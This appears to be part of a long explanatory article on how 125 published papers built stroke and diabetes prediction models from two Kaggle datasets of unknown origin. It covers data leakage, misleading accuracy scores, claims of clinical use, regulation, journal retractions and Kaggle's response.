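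Jagwani's results on the larger table are a real example. The test set had 8,680 people, 157 of whom had a stroke. The results below compare two of the trained models with the trivial one. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. For the random forest, Jagwani added artificial stroke cases to the training data so that the model would give more weight to strokes.

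| Model | Strokes found, out of 157 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no stroke" | 0 | 0 | 98.2% |
| XGBoost | 6 | 24 | 98.0% |
| Random forest | 131 | 2,361 | 72.5% |

The XGBoost model was slightly less accurate than the trivial one and missed 151 strokes. The random forest had by far the lowest accuracy but found most of the strokes, with about 18 false alarms for each one it found. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it flags, since an unnecessary drug might harm them but a free blood pressure check does little harm. Jagwani recognised the problem with accuracy and used it only as a supplementary measure.

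Nwosu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all 548 people with a stroke and picking 548 of the others at random. A model that always answers "no stroke" is then right only half the time, so their best model's accuracy of 75% means it had learned something from the table. But strokes are less common among a clinic's patients than in this sample. If the model were right for 75% of each group in the full 29,072 records, it would find 411 strokes and raise 7,131 false alarms, and only about one in 18 of the people it flagged would have had a stroke.

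## The 125 papers and why good test scores did not reveal the problem

Most of the 125 papers are about stroke, and they come from teams in 32 countries, so the problem was not confined to one laboratory. No publisher dominates either. According to Retraction Watch, Springer Nature and MDPI had each published 11 of the 124 papers in the preprint, Elsevier had published nine, and other publishers accounted for the remaining three-quarters. Хусаинов reports that the number of papers was still rising.

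Gibson told The Medical Republic that collecting data takes a lot of time and resources, so finding existing data speeds up research dramatically.

Many ethics committees don't require a full review for studies of anonymous public data, so the lack of an ethics statement in most of the papers is less damning than it sounds. But such exemptions assume that the data was collected properly, which nobody could check here.

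The practical recommendations in 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers are harder to excuse. The researchers thought their models could help real patients, and usually had a good test score to support that belief.

### One paper from download to clinical claim

Ramya Sree and Mohan Kumar (2026) applied all the usual steps to the stroke file in *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*. PLOS One published the paper in April 2026, after the preprint had counted 124 papers, so it may not be among the 125.

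The paper was meant to demonstrate federated learning, in which several hospitals each train a model on their own patients and send only the model's weights to a central server. The server averages the weights, and the patient records never leave the hospitals.

They began by downloading fedesoriano's stroke table and a different Kaggle user's set of 2,501 brain scans, 950 of which were labelled as showing a stroke. They should have checked the data's provenance at this point, before doing any other work. Anyone who looked for information about who the patients in the table were would have found only the words "Confidential Source".

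The authors then cleaned the data by filling in missing numbers with the column's mean or median and rescaling measurements such as age and glucose to run from 0 to 1. They also balanced the scans with SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), which creates extra examples of the rarer outcome by blending existing ones.

They then joined the table to the scans by a "shared unique id". They should have checked provenance again at this step, because nothing suggests that the two files describe the same people, and an ID number that appears in both is not evidence that they do. The paper states that matching ages, sexes and scan times confirmed the join, but its list of the table's columns includes no times. The table has 249 people with a stroke, and all 950 stroke scans would have to come from them. Any scan that SMOTE had generated would also have no patient to match.

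Elsewhere, the paper describes the data as 2,000 patient records with laboratory results and justifies part of the network's design by citing the needs of chest scans.

For training, the authors divided the joined data into three equal parts to represent three hospitals. They trained a neural network on each part and averaged the weights. This method is meant to protect the privacy of records, but anyone can download the records used here.

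The final model had an accuracy of 99%. Its precision (the share of people it flagged who had a stroke) was 98.21%, and its recall (the share of strokes it found) was 98%. The paper also lists an F1 score of 98.78%. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, so it can't be higher than both of them. At least one of the figures for precision, recall and F1 must therefore be wrong.

The last step of the published algorithm is to deploy the model. The paper describes the design as easy to integrate into hospitals, although it leaves testing with doctors to future work.

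### What a held-out test measures

Researchers usually test a model on records they did not use to train it. They might train it on 80% of a dataset and test it on the other 20%. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the dataset into five parts and repeat the training and testing five times, using a different part as the test set each time. Both methods are forms of internal validation, because the training and test records come from the same dataset. External validation means testing the model on patients from a different, independently collected source.

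Internal validation can show that a model has memorised its training records instead of learning a general pattern. It estimates how well the model would do on more records like those in the file. If a computer program generated the file, those records would be more output from that program.

Suppose a programmer invents 10,000 patients and records a stroke for everyone who is over 60 and has a glucose level above 150. To make the table less tidy, the programmer reverses 1% of the outcomes at random. A researcher downloads the table, trains a decision tree on 8,000 patients and keeps 2,000 for testing. The tree easily finds the two thresholds. In the test set, 200 people exceed both, and nearly all of them have a recorded stroke.

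A clinic then applies the tree to 2,000 real people, 100 of whom will have a stroke in the next ten years. Again, 200 people exceed both thresholds. But real strokes also depend on blood pressure, irregular heartbeats and many other factors that the programmer left out, so only 20 of the 200 have a stroke.

| | Invented patients in the test set | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 2,000 |
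| Strokes | 216 | 100 |
| Strokes found | 198 (92%) | 20 (20%) |
| False alarms | 2 | 180 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.55 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking.

The researcher in this example did nothing wrong after the download. The model had not seen the test patients before, and its excellent score would barely change with a different split or a million more rows from the same program. The score correctly measures how well the model learned the programmer's rule.

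Test scores can also mislead when the measurements are real. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* lists ways researchers can inflate an AUC, including using a predictor that is a proxy for the outcome. This mistake is easy to make with the diabetes file because one of its eight predictors is HbA1c, and doctors commonly diagnose diabetes when a person's HbA1c is 6.5% or higher. A model that learns this threshold will score well on any set of genuine records, but doctors will learn little from it that they didn't already know from the blood test.

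External validation would be much more likely to expose an invented rule, but few researchers do it. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) surveyed 13 years of studies in leading medical informatics journals and found that fewer than 4% had tested their systems on data from a different setting. The Kaggle papers relied on internal tests, which is a bad custom of the whole field.

Even an external test can mislead if the second dataset is a copy of the first. A researcher who trained a model on fedesoriano's file and looked for independent patients might find the *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* on Mendeley Data, which has nearly the same description as fedesoriano's file. If the records match too, the model would pass the test easily. To rule this out, the researcher would need to know where both files came from.

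### Copies that end up in the test

Internal tests work only if the test records are new to the model. Хусаинов reports that 6,939 rows in the diabetes file, about 7% of the total, are exact repeats. If each matches one other row and a researcher randomly sets aside a fifth of the file for testing, about 1,100 of the 20,000 test records will have a copy in the training data. This probably raises the scores only slightly, since most people in the file don't have diabetes and are easy to classify.

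Copying the rare cases before splitting the file can do far more damage. Researchers copy them because many methods give too little weight to a small group.

Shuffling the stroke labels in the last column of the stroke file would remove any relationship with age, glucose or anything else, so no model could predict them. Suppose we then copied the 249 stroke records until they were as numerous as the 4,861 others, making about 20 of each, and randomly set aside a fifth of the enlarged table for testing. Almost every stroke record in the test set would have copies in the training set.

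A nearest-neighbour model gives each new person the outcome of the most similar person in the training data. For a stroke record in the test set, the most similar training record is its own copy, so the model identifies every stroke. It wrongly predicts a stroke for only about 6% of the others, because roughly that share of the distinct people in the training data had one. The model is therefore about 97% accurate, even though nothing in the table predicts stroke.

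If the researcher had split the table first and copied only the training records, the same model would have found about 5% of the strokes and had an AUC of 0.5.

SMOTE causes a milder version of this problem. It might blend two stroke patients aged 70 and 74, with glucose levels of 180 and 200, into a new patient aged 72 with a level of 190. If the new patient lands in the test set and the two originals in the training set, the model is tested on a patient very similar to two it was trained on. Ramya Sree and Mohan Kumar list balancing in the first of their algorithm's nine steps, and no step sets aside test records. This could have contributed to their 99% score, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

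Readers could check the order of the steps if they had the code, but they rarely have it. Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and MIT reviewed about 4,000 studies of clinical prediction models and found shared code for only 12% of them, according to OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026). The shared code rarely reproduced the results.

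### Comparing the scores with established models

Predicting strokes is difficult. Haris and colleagues combined tests of two established models, the revised Framingham stroke score and Basic IS, covering 969,514 people in total. Both models had an AUC of about 0.71. When the reviewers excluded the groups used to develop the models and the studies at high risk of bias, the AUC was 0.67 for the Framingham score and 0.70 for Basic IS.

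Shaabeth and Lafta got much higher figures on the Kaggle stroke file, but not on the two other datasets they used. One consists of 4,603 participants in the American health survey NHANES, and the other is the Framingham data in which they had relabelled heart disease as stroke. The table shows the AUC of three methods trained and tested within each dataset.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
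|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle stroke file | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| NHANES | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Framingham | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The 0.84 has an innocent explanation. The Kaggle file includes children, and any sensible model will rate a 70-year-old as likelier than a child to have had a stroke. People with a stroke are on average about 26 years older than the rest. If ages typically differ from the average by 13 years in the stroke group and 22 years in the other, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.84. Established scores are for adults, mostly middle-aged or older, so they have to rank people of similar ages, which is harder. They also predict new strokes, whereas the Kaggle file may record old ones.

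The scores of 0.97 and 1.00 are much harder to explain this way. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models can both memorise individual records, and they beat logistic regression only on the Kaggle file. Leaked records would produce this pattern. Shaabeth and Lafta write that they applied SMOTE only to the training part of each split, which is the correct procedure, so any leak must have come from somewhere else. They also describe their copy of the data as "recently modified", and their reference for it leads to Uddin's synthetic records, so it is uncertain which file produced the near-perfect scores.

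They also tested models across datasets. A model trained on the Kaggle file had an AUC of 0.99 on that file, 0.62 on NHANES and 0.58 on the Framingham data. The Framingham result means little because the outcome was a different disease. On NHANES, the Kaggle model did nearly as well as a model trained on NHANES itself, which reached only 0.64, perhaps because both had learned that strokes are more common in old people. The experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt the 0.99 than to doubt the Kaggle file.

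A researcher familiar with published results for stroke models would have seen a score of 0.99 as a reason to look for a mistake. Many authors, and apparently their reviewers, treated such scores as achievements.

### How reuse came to count as evidence

Once a journal had published a few of these models, later researchers could cite them instead of examining the data. Gibson and colleagues found that 86 review articles cited models from the 125 papers. Barnett told Retraction Watch that "there's a kind of laundering effect there", because few people go back to the original data once a paper appears in a meta-analysis. Some of the 86 reviews may have cited the models as examples of poor work, but a reader of a review usually sees a model's name and score without seeing the data's download page.

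*The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, gives an idea of how this happens. It describes ten of its included studies as using data "from Kaggle", three as using electronic health records and two as using disease registries. It thus lists Kaggle as if it were another kind of medical source, although Kaggle only stores data. The ten studies may have used several different Kaggle files, and the review is not necessarily one of the 86.

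Gibson and Barnett criticised one paper on PubPeer, a website for commenting on published research. The paper's corresponding author, Naeem Ramzan, defended the dataset by citing 25 other articles that had used it, and called it "a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation".

The 25 papers' agreement that the table was usable adds almost nothing to the first team's opinion, because every team had downloaded the same table. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each team had separately contacted the hospital or compared the file with real patients. The conflicting accounts of the stroke file's origin suggest that many authors had not checked it at all. One email from a hospital confirming that it had supplied the records would have been stronger evidence than the 25 citations.

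Graham Walker, a founder of the clinical calculator company MDCalc, made a similar point in a LinkedIn comment that The Medical Republic quotes: "Each layer assumed the previous one had done the work. Nobody did."

### The benchmark defence

Ramzan's phrase "experimental evaluation" suggests a better argument. To find out which of two algorithms works better, researchers need to run both on the same data. Hospital records are usually confidential, so other people can't repeat a comparison that uses them, but anyone can download a Kaggle file and check the result. If the aim is only to compare algorithms, it may not matter whether the patients are real, just as a chess program can be tested on invented positions. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that such datasets are for "benchmarking and development", and that medical researchers and doctors should not rely on them as their main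 evidence.

This is a good defence of some work. If a paper claimed only to have made random forests run twice as fast on the stroke file, that claim could be true even if the data did not come from a hospital.

The defence weakens when a paper claims that one algorithm is better than another at predicting strokes, because the ranking might hold only for that file. In Shaabeth and Lafta's results, the random forest far outperforms logistic regression on the Kaggle data but scores exactly the same on the other two datasets. If a simple program generated a file, the winner may be the algorithm that best imitates the program. In the invented example, the decision tree would beat logistic regression because the programmer had used thresholds.

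The stroke file is also too small for close comparisons between models. A test set with a fifth of its records contains about 50 strokes. If a model's true recall is 80%, chance alone could easily put the measured figure anywhere from about 70% to 90%. If 100 teams each tested an equally good model on a different random fifth, the best result would probably be at least 46 of the 50 strokes found, a recall of 92%, and that team might conclude that its model was better than the others. Yet papers often present a lead of one or two percentage points as progress. Ramya Sree and Mohan Kumar's model beat their random forest by 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

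A proper benchmark would also specify the test records and the rules for preparing the data, as many machine-learning competitions do. In the Kaggle papers, researchers chose their own. Some deleted incomplete records and others filled in the gaps, and they balanced and split the data in different ways. A difference between two published scores might therefore come entirely from the preparation, not the algorithms.

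The benchmark defence fails when a paper recommends a model for patients. Comparing two algorithms on a dataset requires only the dataset, but a doctor deciding whether to act on a predicted 12% risk of stroke needs to know how often real people with that score have one. By the study's percentages, about 34 of the stroke papers and four of the diabetes papers made no practical recommendations. The defence could therefore cover at most about 38 of the 125 papers, provided that they also presented the data as a test bed and not as a group of patients.

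## Models said to be in clinical use, online calculators and a patent

Nobody has identified a patient harmed by a model built on either Kaggle file. Whether doctors have relied on one is also less certain than some press coverage suggests. Gibson and colleagues wrote in their abstract that three models "had evidence of use in clinical practice". The Medical Republic described the three as "likely applied" in practice, while ThePrint reported that they "had already been used".

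The public evidence consists of statements by the people who built the models. Retraction Watch describes three papers, presumably the same three, but doesn't name them or the places where doctors supposedly used the models.

### Three claims of clinical use

One article stated that its model would be used at a hospital in Indonesia. Hospitals often abandon plans for new software, because someone has to connect it to the hospital's records and pay for its upkeep, and the doctors have to want it. The hospital may have gone ahead, but the article's statement is at best weak evidence that it did.

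Another paper claimed that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, which would mean that somebody ran it on at least one patient. But it's hard to see how the stroke file could support a diagnosis. Doctors diagnose a stroke from sudden symptoms, such as a drooping face or slurred speech, and from a brain scan that can reveal bleeding or a blocked vessel. The file contains neither. A person's age, marital status and smoking history are the same on the day of a stroke as on the day before, so a model that relied on the file's columns would give almost the same answer on both days. The model may have used other information, or the claim may mean only that it gave a high probability for someone already diagnosed with a stroke.

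A single correct stroke prediction is weak evidence that a model works, because a model that predicted stroke for every patient would also have been correct. The claim is of little value without the numbers of missed strokes and false alarms.

The best evidence of the three comes from authors who said they were deploying their model in a local heart clinic, since they were in a position to know and were describing something already under way. But "deploying" could mean anything from installing the software on one computer to sending every doctor a risk estimate. Hospitals sometimes run a new model silently at first, so that staff can check its predictions against what happens to patients before showing them to doctors, and a trial like that would not have affected anyone's treatment.

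The model is also poorly suited to a heart clinic, because most of the clinic's patients probably have heart disease and most people in the stroke file don't. The model's percentages would be doubtful for these patients even if every record in the file were real.

Retraction Watch reports no confirmation from a hospital or clinic in any of these cases. A useful confirmation would include when staff started using the model, the number of patients and whether doctors saw the estimates. Authors have a reason to exaggerate practical use because it makes a paper look more important. The conflicting accounts of where the stroke file came from are another reason for caution.

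The count of three could just as easily be too low, because Gibson and colleagues looked for written evidence of use, and a clinic that takes a model from a paper has no particular reason to publish that it did so.

### Calculators and apps

Researchers built a further 11 models into tools for a computer or phone, according to The Medical Republic. Such a tool usually asks for details such as age and glucose level, and returns a percentage or a label such as "high risk". A programmer can add a form like this to a finished model in an afternoon with free software, and computing papers often include one as a demonstration. The 11 tools therefore show that the researchers wanted other people to be able to use the models, but they don't show that anyone used them.

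Two of the 11, both stroke risk calculators, were still publicly accessible in July 2026. The other nine may have gone offline or may never have been public. Neither The Medical Republic nor Retraction Watch gives the two calculators' names or web addresses, so readers can't check whether the calculators are still online or whether they have used one of them.

The questions on a calculator's form can suggest whether it was built from the Kaggle stroke file, which has unusual columns for marriage, work and residence. Established stroke scores use factors such as blood pressure readings, diabetes and irregular heartbeat. A calculator that has questions about marriage and self-employment but none about irregular heartbeat may well come from the Kaggle file. The absence of the unusual questions doesn't rule the file out, because a programmer could have dropped those columns.

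A public calculator may be riskier than a model used in a clinic. A doctor can ignore an estimated stroke risk of 2% for a heavy smoker with very high blood pressure, but someone at home might take it as a reason not to see a doctor. There is also no medical record that the person used the calculator, so if they later have a stroke, nobody is likely to connect it with the website.

### The patent and the policy documents

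According to Retraction Watch, the University of Southern California (USC) and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) hold a medical device patent with a link to one of the models. Gibson and colleagues state in their abstract that the patent cites the model.

A patent can cite work that the invention does not use. Inventors cite earlier work to explain a medical problem or to show how their invention differs from what already exists, and patent examiners add citations when they search for similar inventions. A Kaggle-based model might appear in a patent's opening paragraphs only as an example of earlier attempts to predict strokes. The model would be part of the invention only if the patent described it as a component or included it in the claims, which define what the owner can stop others from making. Even then, the patent would not show that the device was safe or that any patient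 had used it. Patent offices check whether an invention is new and not obvious, and leave its safety to medical regulators.

Retraction Watch doesn't describe the patented device. Caltech and USC have worked together on at least one device for assessing stroke risk, which may or may not be the patented one. Huang, Mahler and colleagues (2024) tested this portable device in *Correlating stroke risk with non-invasive cerebrovascular perfusion dynamics*. It shines laser light into the head and uses the way moving blood disturbs the returning light to track blood flow and volume in the brain while the wearer holds their breath. According to Optica's *New wearable laser device monitors brain blood flow to gauge stroke risk*, it could distinguish between people at low and high risk in a group of 50 volunteers.

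If this is the patented device, a Kaggle-based model probably had little to do with that result, because the device measures blood flow directly and doesn't need a table of ages and smoking habits. Abrams (2024) reports in *USC-Caltech team tests new noninvasive tool to predict stroke risk* that the researchers compared the device with a Cleveland Clinic calculator's estimate of each volunteer's risk.

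That comparison suggests how a bad model could undermine the evaluation of a device that doesn't contain it. If the researchers had sorted their volunteers with a Kaggle-based model, they would have been testing whether the headset's results matched the model's. A close match would have looked like success even if the model was wrong about who was at high risk.

The study found no policy documents that cited any of the models. This is its most reassuring result on clinical use, because an official guideline can change the practice of thousands of doctors, which a paper from one clinic usually can't. But the models could still reach guidelines, which take years to write, because guideline panels often start from review articles and dozens of these cite the models. The panels may also have little help in spotting a bad model. According to The Medical Republic, a recent scoping review in the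 *BMJ* found a lack of guidance on prediction models in documents on developing clinical guidelines.

### How a wrong estimate would harm patients

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients who have never had a stroke. Its doctors offer a preventive drug to everyone whose ten-year stroke risk is at least 10%. The drug prevents a quarter of strokes and causes a serious side effect in 2% of people who take it.

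The clinic estimates risk with a model that gives too much weight to age and too little to smoking and blood pressure. A model trained on the Kaggle stroke file could plausibly have this fault, because surprisingly few of the stroke patients in it have high blood pressure.

| Patients | Number | True risk | Model's estimate | Strokes in ten years without the drug | Does the clinic offer the drug? |
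|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers in their fifties with high blood pressure | 150 | 16% | 6% | 24 | No |
| Healthy people in their seventies | 200 | 6% | 14% | 12 | Yes |
| People in their seventies with high blood pressure | 100 | 20% | 18% | 20 | Yes |
| Everyone else | 550 | 2% | 2% | 11 | No |

This model is badly calibrated, meaning that the risks it predicts for people don't match how often they have strokes. The 150 smokers don't get a drug that would have prevented six of their 24 strokes. The clinic gives the drug to the 200 healthy older people, even though they don't need it under the clinic's own rule. In that group, the drug prevents three strokes and causes four serious side effects.

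With correct estimates, the clinic would treat 250 people, preventing 11 strokes and causing five serious side effects. With the model, it treats 300, preventing eight strokes and causing six serious side effects. The model's errors therefore lead to three more strokes and one more serious side effect over ten years.

Whether adopting the model does harm overall depends on what it replaces. The clinic still prevents eight strokes compared with offering the drug to nobody. If the clinic gave up a well-tested risk score to use the model, its patients would probably be worse off.

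The clinic would have trouble noticing the problem. The model predicts 66 strokes among all 1,000 patients, and without the drug there would be 67, so the model would look excellent if the clinic checked only the total. An individual case wouldn't reveal the problem either. If a smoker with an estimated risk of 6% has a stroke, the doctor can't conclude that the estimate was wrong, because about six in every 100 people with that estimate should have one. The clinic would have to follow its patients for years and compare predictions with outcomes in each group. Even for established stroke models, fewer than half of the studies report this kind of check, known as calibration.

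Gibson and colleagues searched for papers, tools and patents but did not follow patients. If a model had caused a few extra strokes in a clinic, probably nobody would know, so the lack of known victims is only weak reassurance.

High published scores make such errors more dangerous because a doctor who believes a model is 99% accurate is less likely to overrule it. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* includes a similar warning that overly optimistic models can lead to worse clinical decisions.

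### What regulators require

Graham Walker, the MDCalc founder, wrote in the LinkedIn comment quoted by The Medical Republic that people now have to ask "which of these are even allowed to count as medicine?" In the United States, the European Union and Australia, whether software counts as a medical device depends first on its intended purpose. Even a web page can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or predict disease. A label such as "for education only" makes little difference if the rest of the page presents the tool as a way for people to assess their own risk.

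US law does not specifically require makers of medical devices to document the origin of their training data. For many devices, the maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices explain where their training data came from, how the data were collected and how well the data represent the intended patients. Guidance is not binding, but FDA reviewers can ask for the same information before allowing a device onto the market.

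Some American software is exempt from this review. A 2016 law excludes certain programs that support a health professional's decisions, provided the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA has advised makers who want to use this exclusion to describe the data behind their algorithm, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients. The maker of a tool based on these Kaggle datasets could truthfully say almost nothing about where the data came from.

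The European Union has the most explicit requirement, but it does not apply yet. Under the AI Act of 2024, makers of high-risk systems must have procedures covering how they collected their data and where it came from. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Medical software is generally high-risk under the Act if device law requires an outside body to certify it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The original deadline for such products was August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. Until the requirement applies, makers of medical software must follow the EU's existing device law, which requires clinical evidence but has no equivalent rule on where training data comes from.

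Australia already requires makers of medical software to ensure that the data influencing the software's performance are representative and of sufficient quality, and to manage the data to reduce bias. Nobody can show that the Kaggle files are representative, because the population they came from is unknown. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, the Australian regulator, doesn't require registration for some software that only supports health professionals' decisions, but the data rule still applies to it.

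Free calculators and tools that a clinic makes for itself are harder cases:

| | Free web calculator | Clinic's own tool |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A calculator for patients can be a device, although the FDA often chooses not to act against low-risk tools. The 2016 exclusion covers only tools for professionals | Doctors who write software solely for their own practice, and don't promote it to others, generally need not register it |
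| European Union | Device law applies if someone supplies the calculator as part of a commercial activity, even at no charge | A hospital can avoid outside certification if no equivalent product meets its patients' needs. It must still meet the basic safety requirements and can't pass the tool to another organisation |
| Australia | Giving a device away counts as supplying it, so being free is no exemption | Using a device to treat someone else also counts as supply, so making it in-house is no automatic exemption |

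The heart clinic and the two stroke calculators could fall into these gaps, depending on which countries they are in and who runs them. A university group that posts a calculator as a demonstration might argue that this isn't commercial activity, and a doctor who builds a tool for one clinic might never have to show it to a regulator.

Gibson told The Medical Republic that legislation and regulation are lagging behind prediction models. The European deadline is an example, but stricter wording about data would not help much with a tool that no regulator has seen. Unless someone complains, the only check may be the doctor using it, and Gibson said general practitioners may not have time to assess whether a model is valid.

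## Retractions, publishers' investigations and Kaggle's defence

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the 125 papers that used the two Kaggle files, according to QUT. Kaggle saw no reason to remove either file, and researchers were still publishing new work based on the stroke table.

### Retractions at *Scientific Reports*

*Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, issued at least five of the retractions. On 7 April, about six weeks after the preprint appeared, its editors retracted a paper by El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues on explaining a model's stroke predictions. On 13 April they retracted one by Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, whose corresponding author, Naeem Ramzan, had answered Gibson and Barnett's concerns on PubPeer by citing 25 other articles that used the stroke file. They retracted a paper by Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi on 26 May and the paper by Karpagam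 and colleagues, which used both files, on 3 June.

| Paper | Published | Retracted | Authors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Geneedy and colleagues | July 2025 | 7 April 2026 | Two agreed, three disagreed |
| Hassan and colleagues | May 2024 | 13 April 2026 | All five disagreed |
| Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi | August 2024 | 26 May 2026 | Both disagreed |
| Karpagam and colleagues | April 2025 | 3 June 2026 | One disagreed, six did not reply |

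In both April notices, the editors wrote that they no longer had confidence in the results because the authors could tell them nothing more about the "provenance or accuracy" of the data. In the two later notices, they wrote that the provenance and validity of the data "cannot be confirmed". The April wording suggests that better-informed authors might have avoided retraction. The later wording is about the files themselves, so it would apply to every paper that trained and tested a model on them.

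The editors did not publish the authors' reasons for disagreeing. On PubPeer, Ramzan had called the stroke file an accepted resource for "experimental evaluation", but the retracted paper's title claims "identification of key risk factors for stroke", which is possible only if the people in the file are real.

In May, Retraction Watch counted three papers that the journal had retracted because the authors could not account for the data, and three more under investigation. The editors had retracted two of the papers under investigation by late July, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). That brought the total to five retractions, with one investigation apparently still open. QUT doesn't name its seven papers, but one of the other two may be the stroke study that a journal had already retracted when Gibson's team checked.

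### Why the editors did not need proof of fabrication

Editors retract a paper when readers can no longer rely on its findings. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance most large publishers follow, says the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish authors. An editor can therefore judge a result unreliable without deciding whether anyone behaved badly.

The Kaggle papers' authors claimed to predict strokes or diabetes in patients, so they had to show that the records described patients. Their results are like those from a blood sample in a tube with no name on it. A doctor can't use such a result, even if the blood is genuine and the analysis flawless, and nobody would insist on proof of tampering before discarding it.

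*Scientific Reports* had used similar reasoning before. In October 2025 it retracted a paper by Wang, Liu and Wu on diagnosing oral cancer. The three had not answered questions about irrelevant references or a request for their data and code. The editors wrote that they had lost confidence in the findings, but did not allege fabrication.

Researchers who wrote the Kaggle papers could fairly reply that their case is different. Wang and colleagues withheld their data, whereas anyone can download the stroke file, so Hassan and colleagues had nothing more to share. This difference matters for judging the researchers' conduct, but it doesn't help a reader find out whether the model works, because nobody can determine that from the file alone.

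Editors could also use the same argument against much older research. Hospitals destroy old records and investigators die, so nobody may now be able to prove where the data in many sound papers from the 1980s came from. But those papers usually name a hospital, the doctors who examined the patients and the years when they did so. Other people could have checked these details at the time, and some probably did. Nobody has ever been able to check the Kaggle files. A sensible rule would retract papers whose data never had a traceable source, but not those whose records were later lost.

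### Case-by-case review or a warning on every paper

Tim Kersjes, head of research integrity at Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that the publisher would act "on a case-by-case basis" on its 11 papers and that authors should have enough time to respond. MDPI said it was already investigating its 11. A spokesperson for Elsevier, which had published nine, said the company would look into the matter. Retraction Watch's July article reported no outcome from MDPI or Elsevier. Publishers that Retraction Watch did not quote published the other 93 of the preprint's 124 papers.

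Barnett and Gibson want journals to issue expressions of concern for all 124 papers, which would warn readers that the papers may be unreliable without retracting them. They also want the owners of online tools built on the files to take the tools down until someone confirms where the data came from.

Journals can issue such warnings quickly. In a two-sentence *Expression of Concern* (2026) on a paper about diagnosing autism, JMIR Publications reported that people had questioned the validity of the dataset and that the editorial office was investigating. Editors can also warn about a whole group of papers without judging each one. In September 2026, the editors of *PLOS One* published an *Expression of Concern* (2026) on a study of migrants' health in China because it belonged to a series of submissions with doubtful peer review. They stated that they had not assessed the article's validity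 and had no concerns about the authors' conduct during the review.

There are good reasons to examine papers individually before retracting them. About 38 of the 125 made no practical recommendations, and some of those may have used the files only to compare algorithms. Others may have tested one method on several datasets, in which case a correction that deletes one set of results might be enough. At least one paper admitted that the stroke data had no known provenance. Authors also deserve a chance to reply before a journal withdraws their work, particularly if their university counts publications when deciding on jobs.

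These reasons are much weaker when it comes to a warning. To justify one, an editor only needs to establish that the paper relied on one of the files, which Gibson's team has already done. Springer Nature has warned readers before finishing an investigation. When Retraction Watch asked about a different stroke paper, which relied on Kaggle photographs, the journal added an editor's note about the reliability of the data, then retracted the paper on 29 June.

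Delay also does harm. Journals retracted at most seven of the papers in the four and a half months between the preprint and QUT's announcement. At that pace, retracting the other 118 would take more than six years, and reviews would go on citing them in the meantime. A warning can damage an honest author's reputation, especially if the journal never resolves it. Editors could reduce that risk by setting a date for a decision and by naming the dataset as the problem, as the *PLOS One* editors did with peer review. On balance, Barnett and Gibson are right to want a warning on every paper that draws conclusions about patients, and Springer Nature is right to decide on retractions one at a time.

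### Kaggle's defence

Kaggle's spokesperson told Retraction Watch that users supply the descriptions, that such datasets are meant for benchmarking, and that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the platform. The spokesperson added that the stroke and diabetes files do not violate the terms of service and that Kaggle would have removed them if they did.

When Gibson reported the misuse to Kaggle, a representative replied that the company was working on marking synthetic data more clearly, but that it was "unclear" what Gibson wanted from it. Gibson told The Medical Republic that Kaggle quickly "washed their hands" of the matter.

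Much of Kaggle's case is reasonable. The company can't check with a hospital about each of more than 550,000 datasets. Some medical archives do check everything. Alan Katz, a senior scientist at the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, says in Dominy (2026), *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, that the centre employs full-time staff to validate new data before adding them. But a website that accepts uploads from anyone, on any subject, could not work that way. The person who uploaded the stroke file also told users it was for education only, so the researchers who built clinical models on it are more to blame than the website that stored it.

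The argument about synthetic data is weaker, because neither uploader described the records as synthetic. Kaggle could label the files as synthetic if it knows that they are. Otherwise, the legitimacy of synthetic data is irrelevant, since the records might be scrambled or badly selected measurements of real people.

Kaggle's statement about benchmarking is also hard to reconcile with the diabetes dataset's page, where the uploader recommended the data for building clinical tools. A researcher relying on that page would have had no reason to think that Kaggle considered the file unsuitable for medical research.

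Ben Van Calster, the biostatistician who helped write TRIPOD+AI, asks repositories for better documentation, which is less than Gibson and Barnett ask for. Kaggle could provide it without verifying anything. An upload form for health data could require the uploader to say who originally collected the data, where and when, or to tick a box marked "unknown". Some uploaders would lie, but fedesoriano, who openly called the stroke file's source confidential, would probably have ticked the box.

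### A removal on grounds of copyright

Kaggle does remove datasets, but it left one online after Barnett told the company it was "scientific nonsense". The dataset was a collection of photographs that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. Many of them showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause, and others showed film stars.

Barnett then used a reverse image search to match four of the photographs to an old article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. Several of them appeared to show a minor. The journal requires written permission to reuse its images, so Barnett alerted its staff and the article's author. The journal complained to Kaggle, which had removed the collection by July. Barnett called copyright "the quickest way to get some of this rubbish taken down" and plans to use it again.

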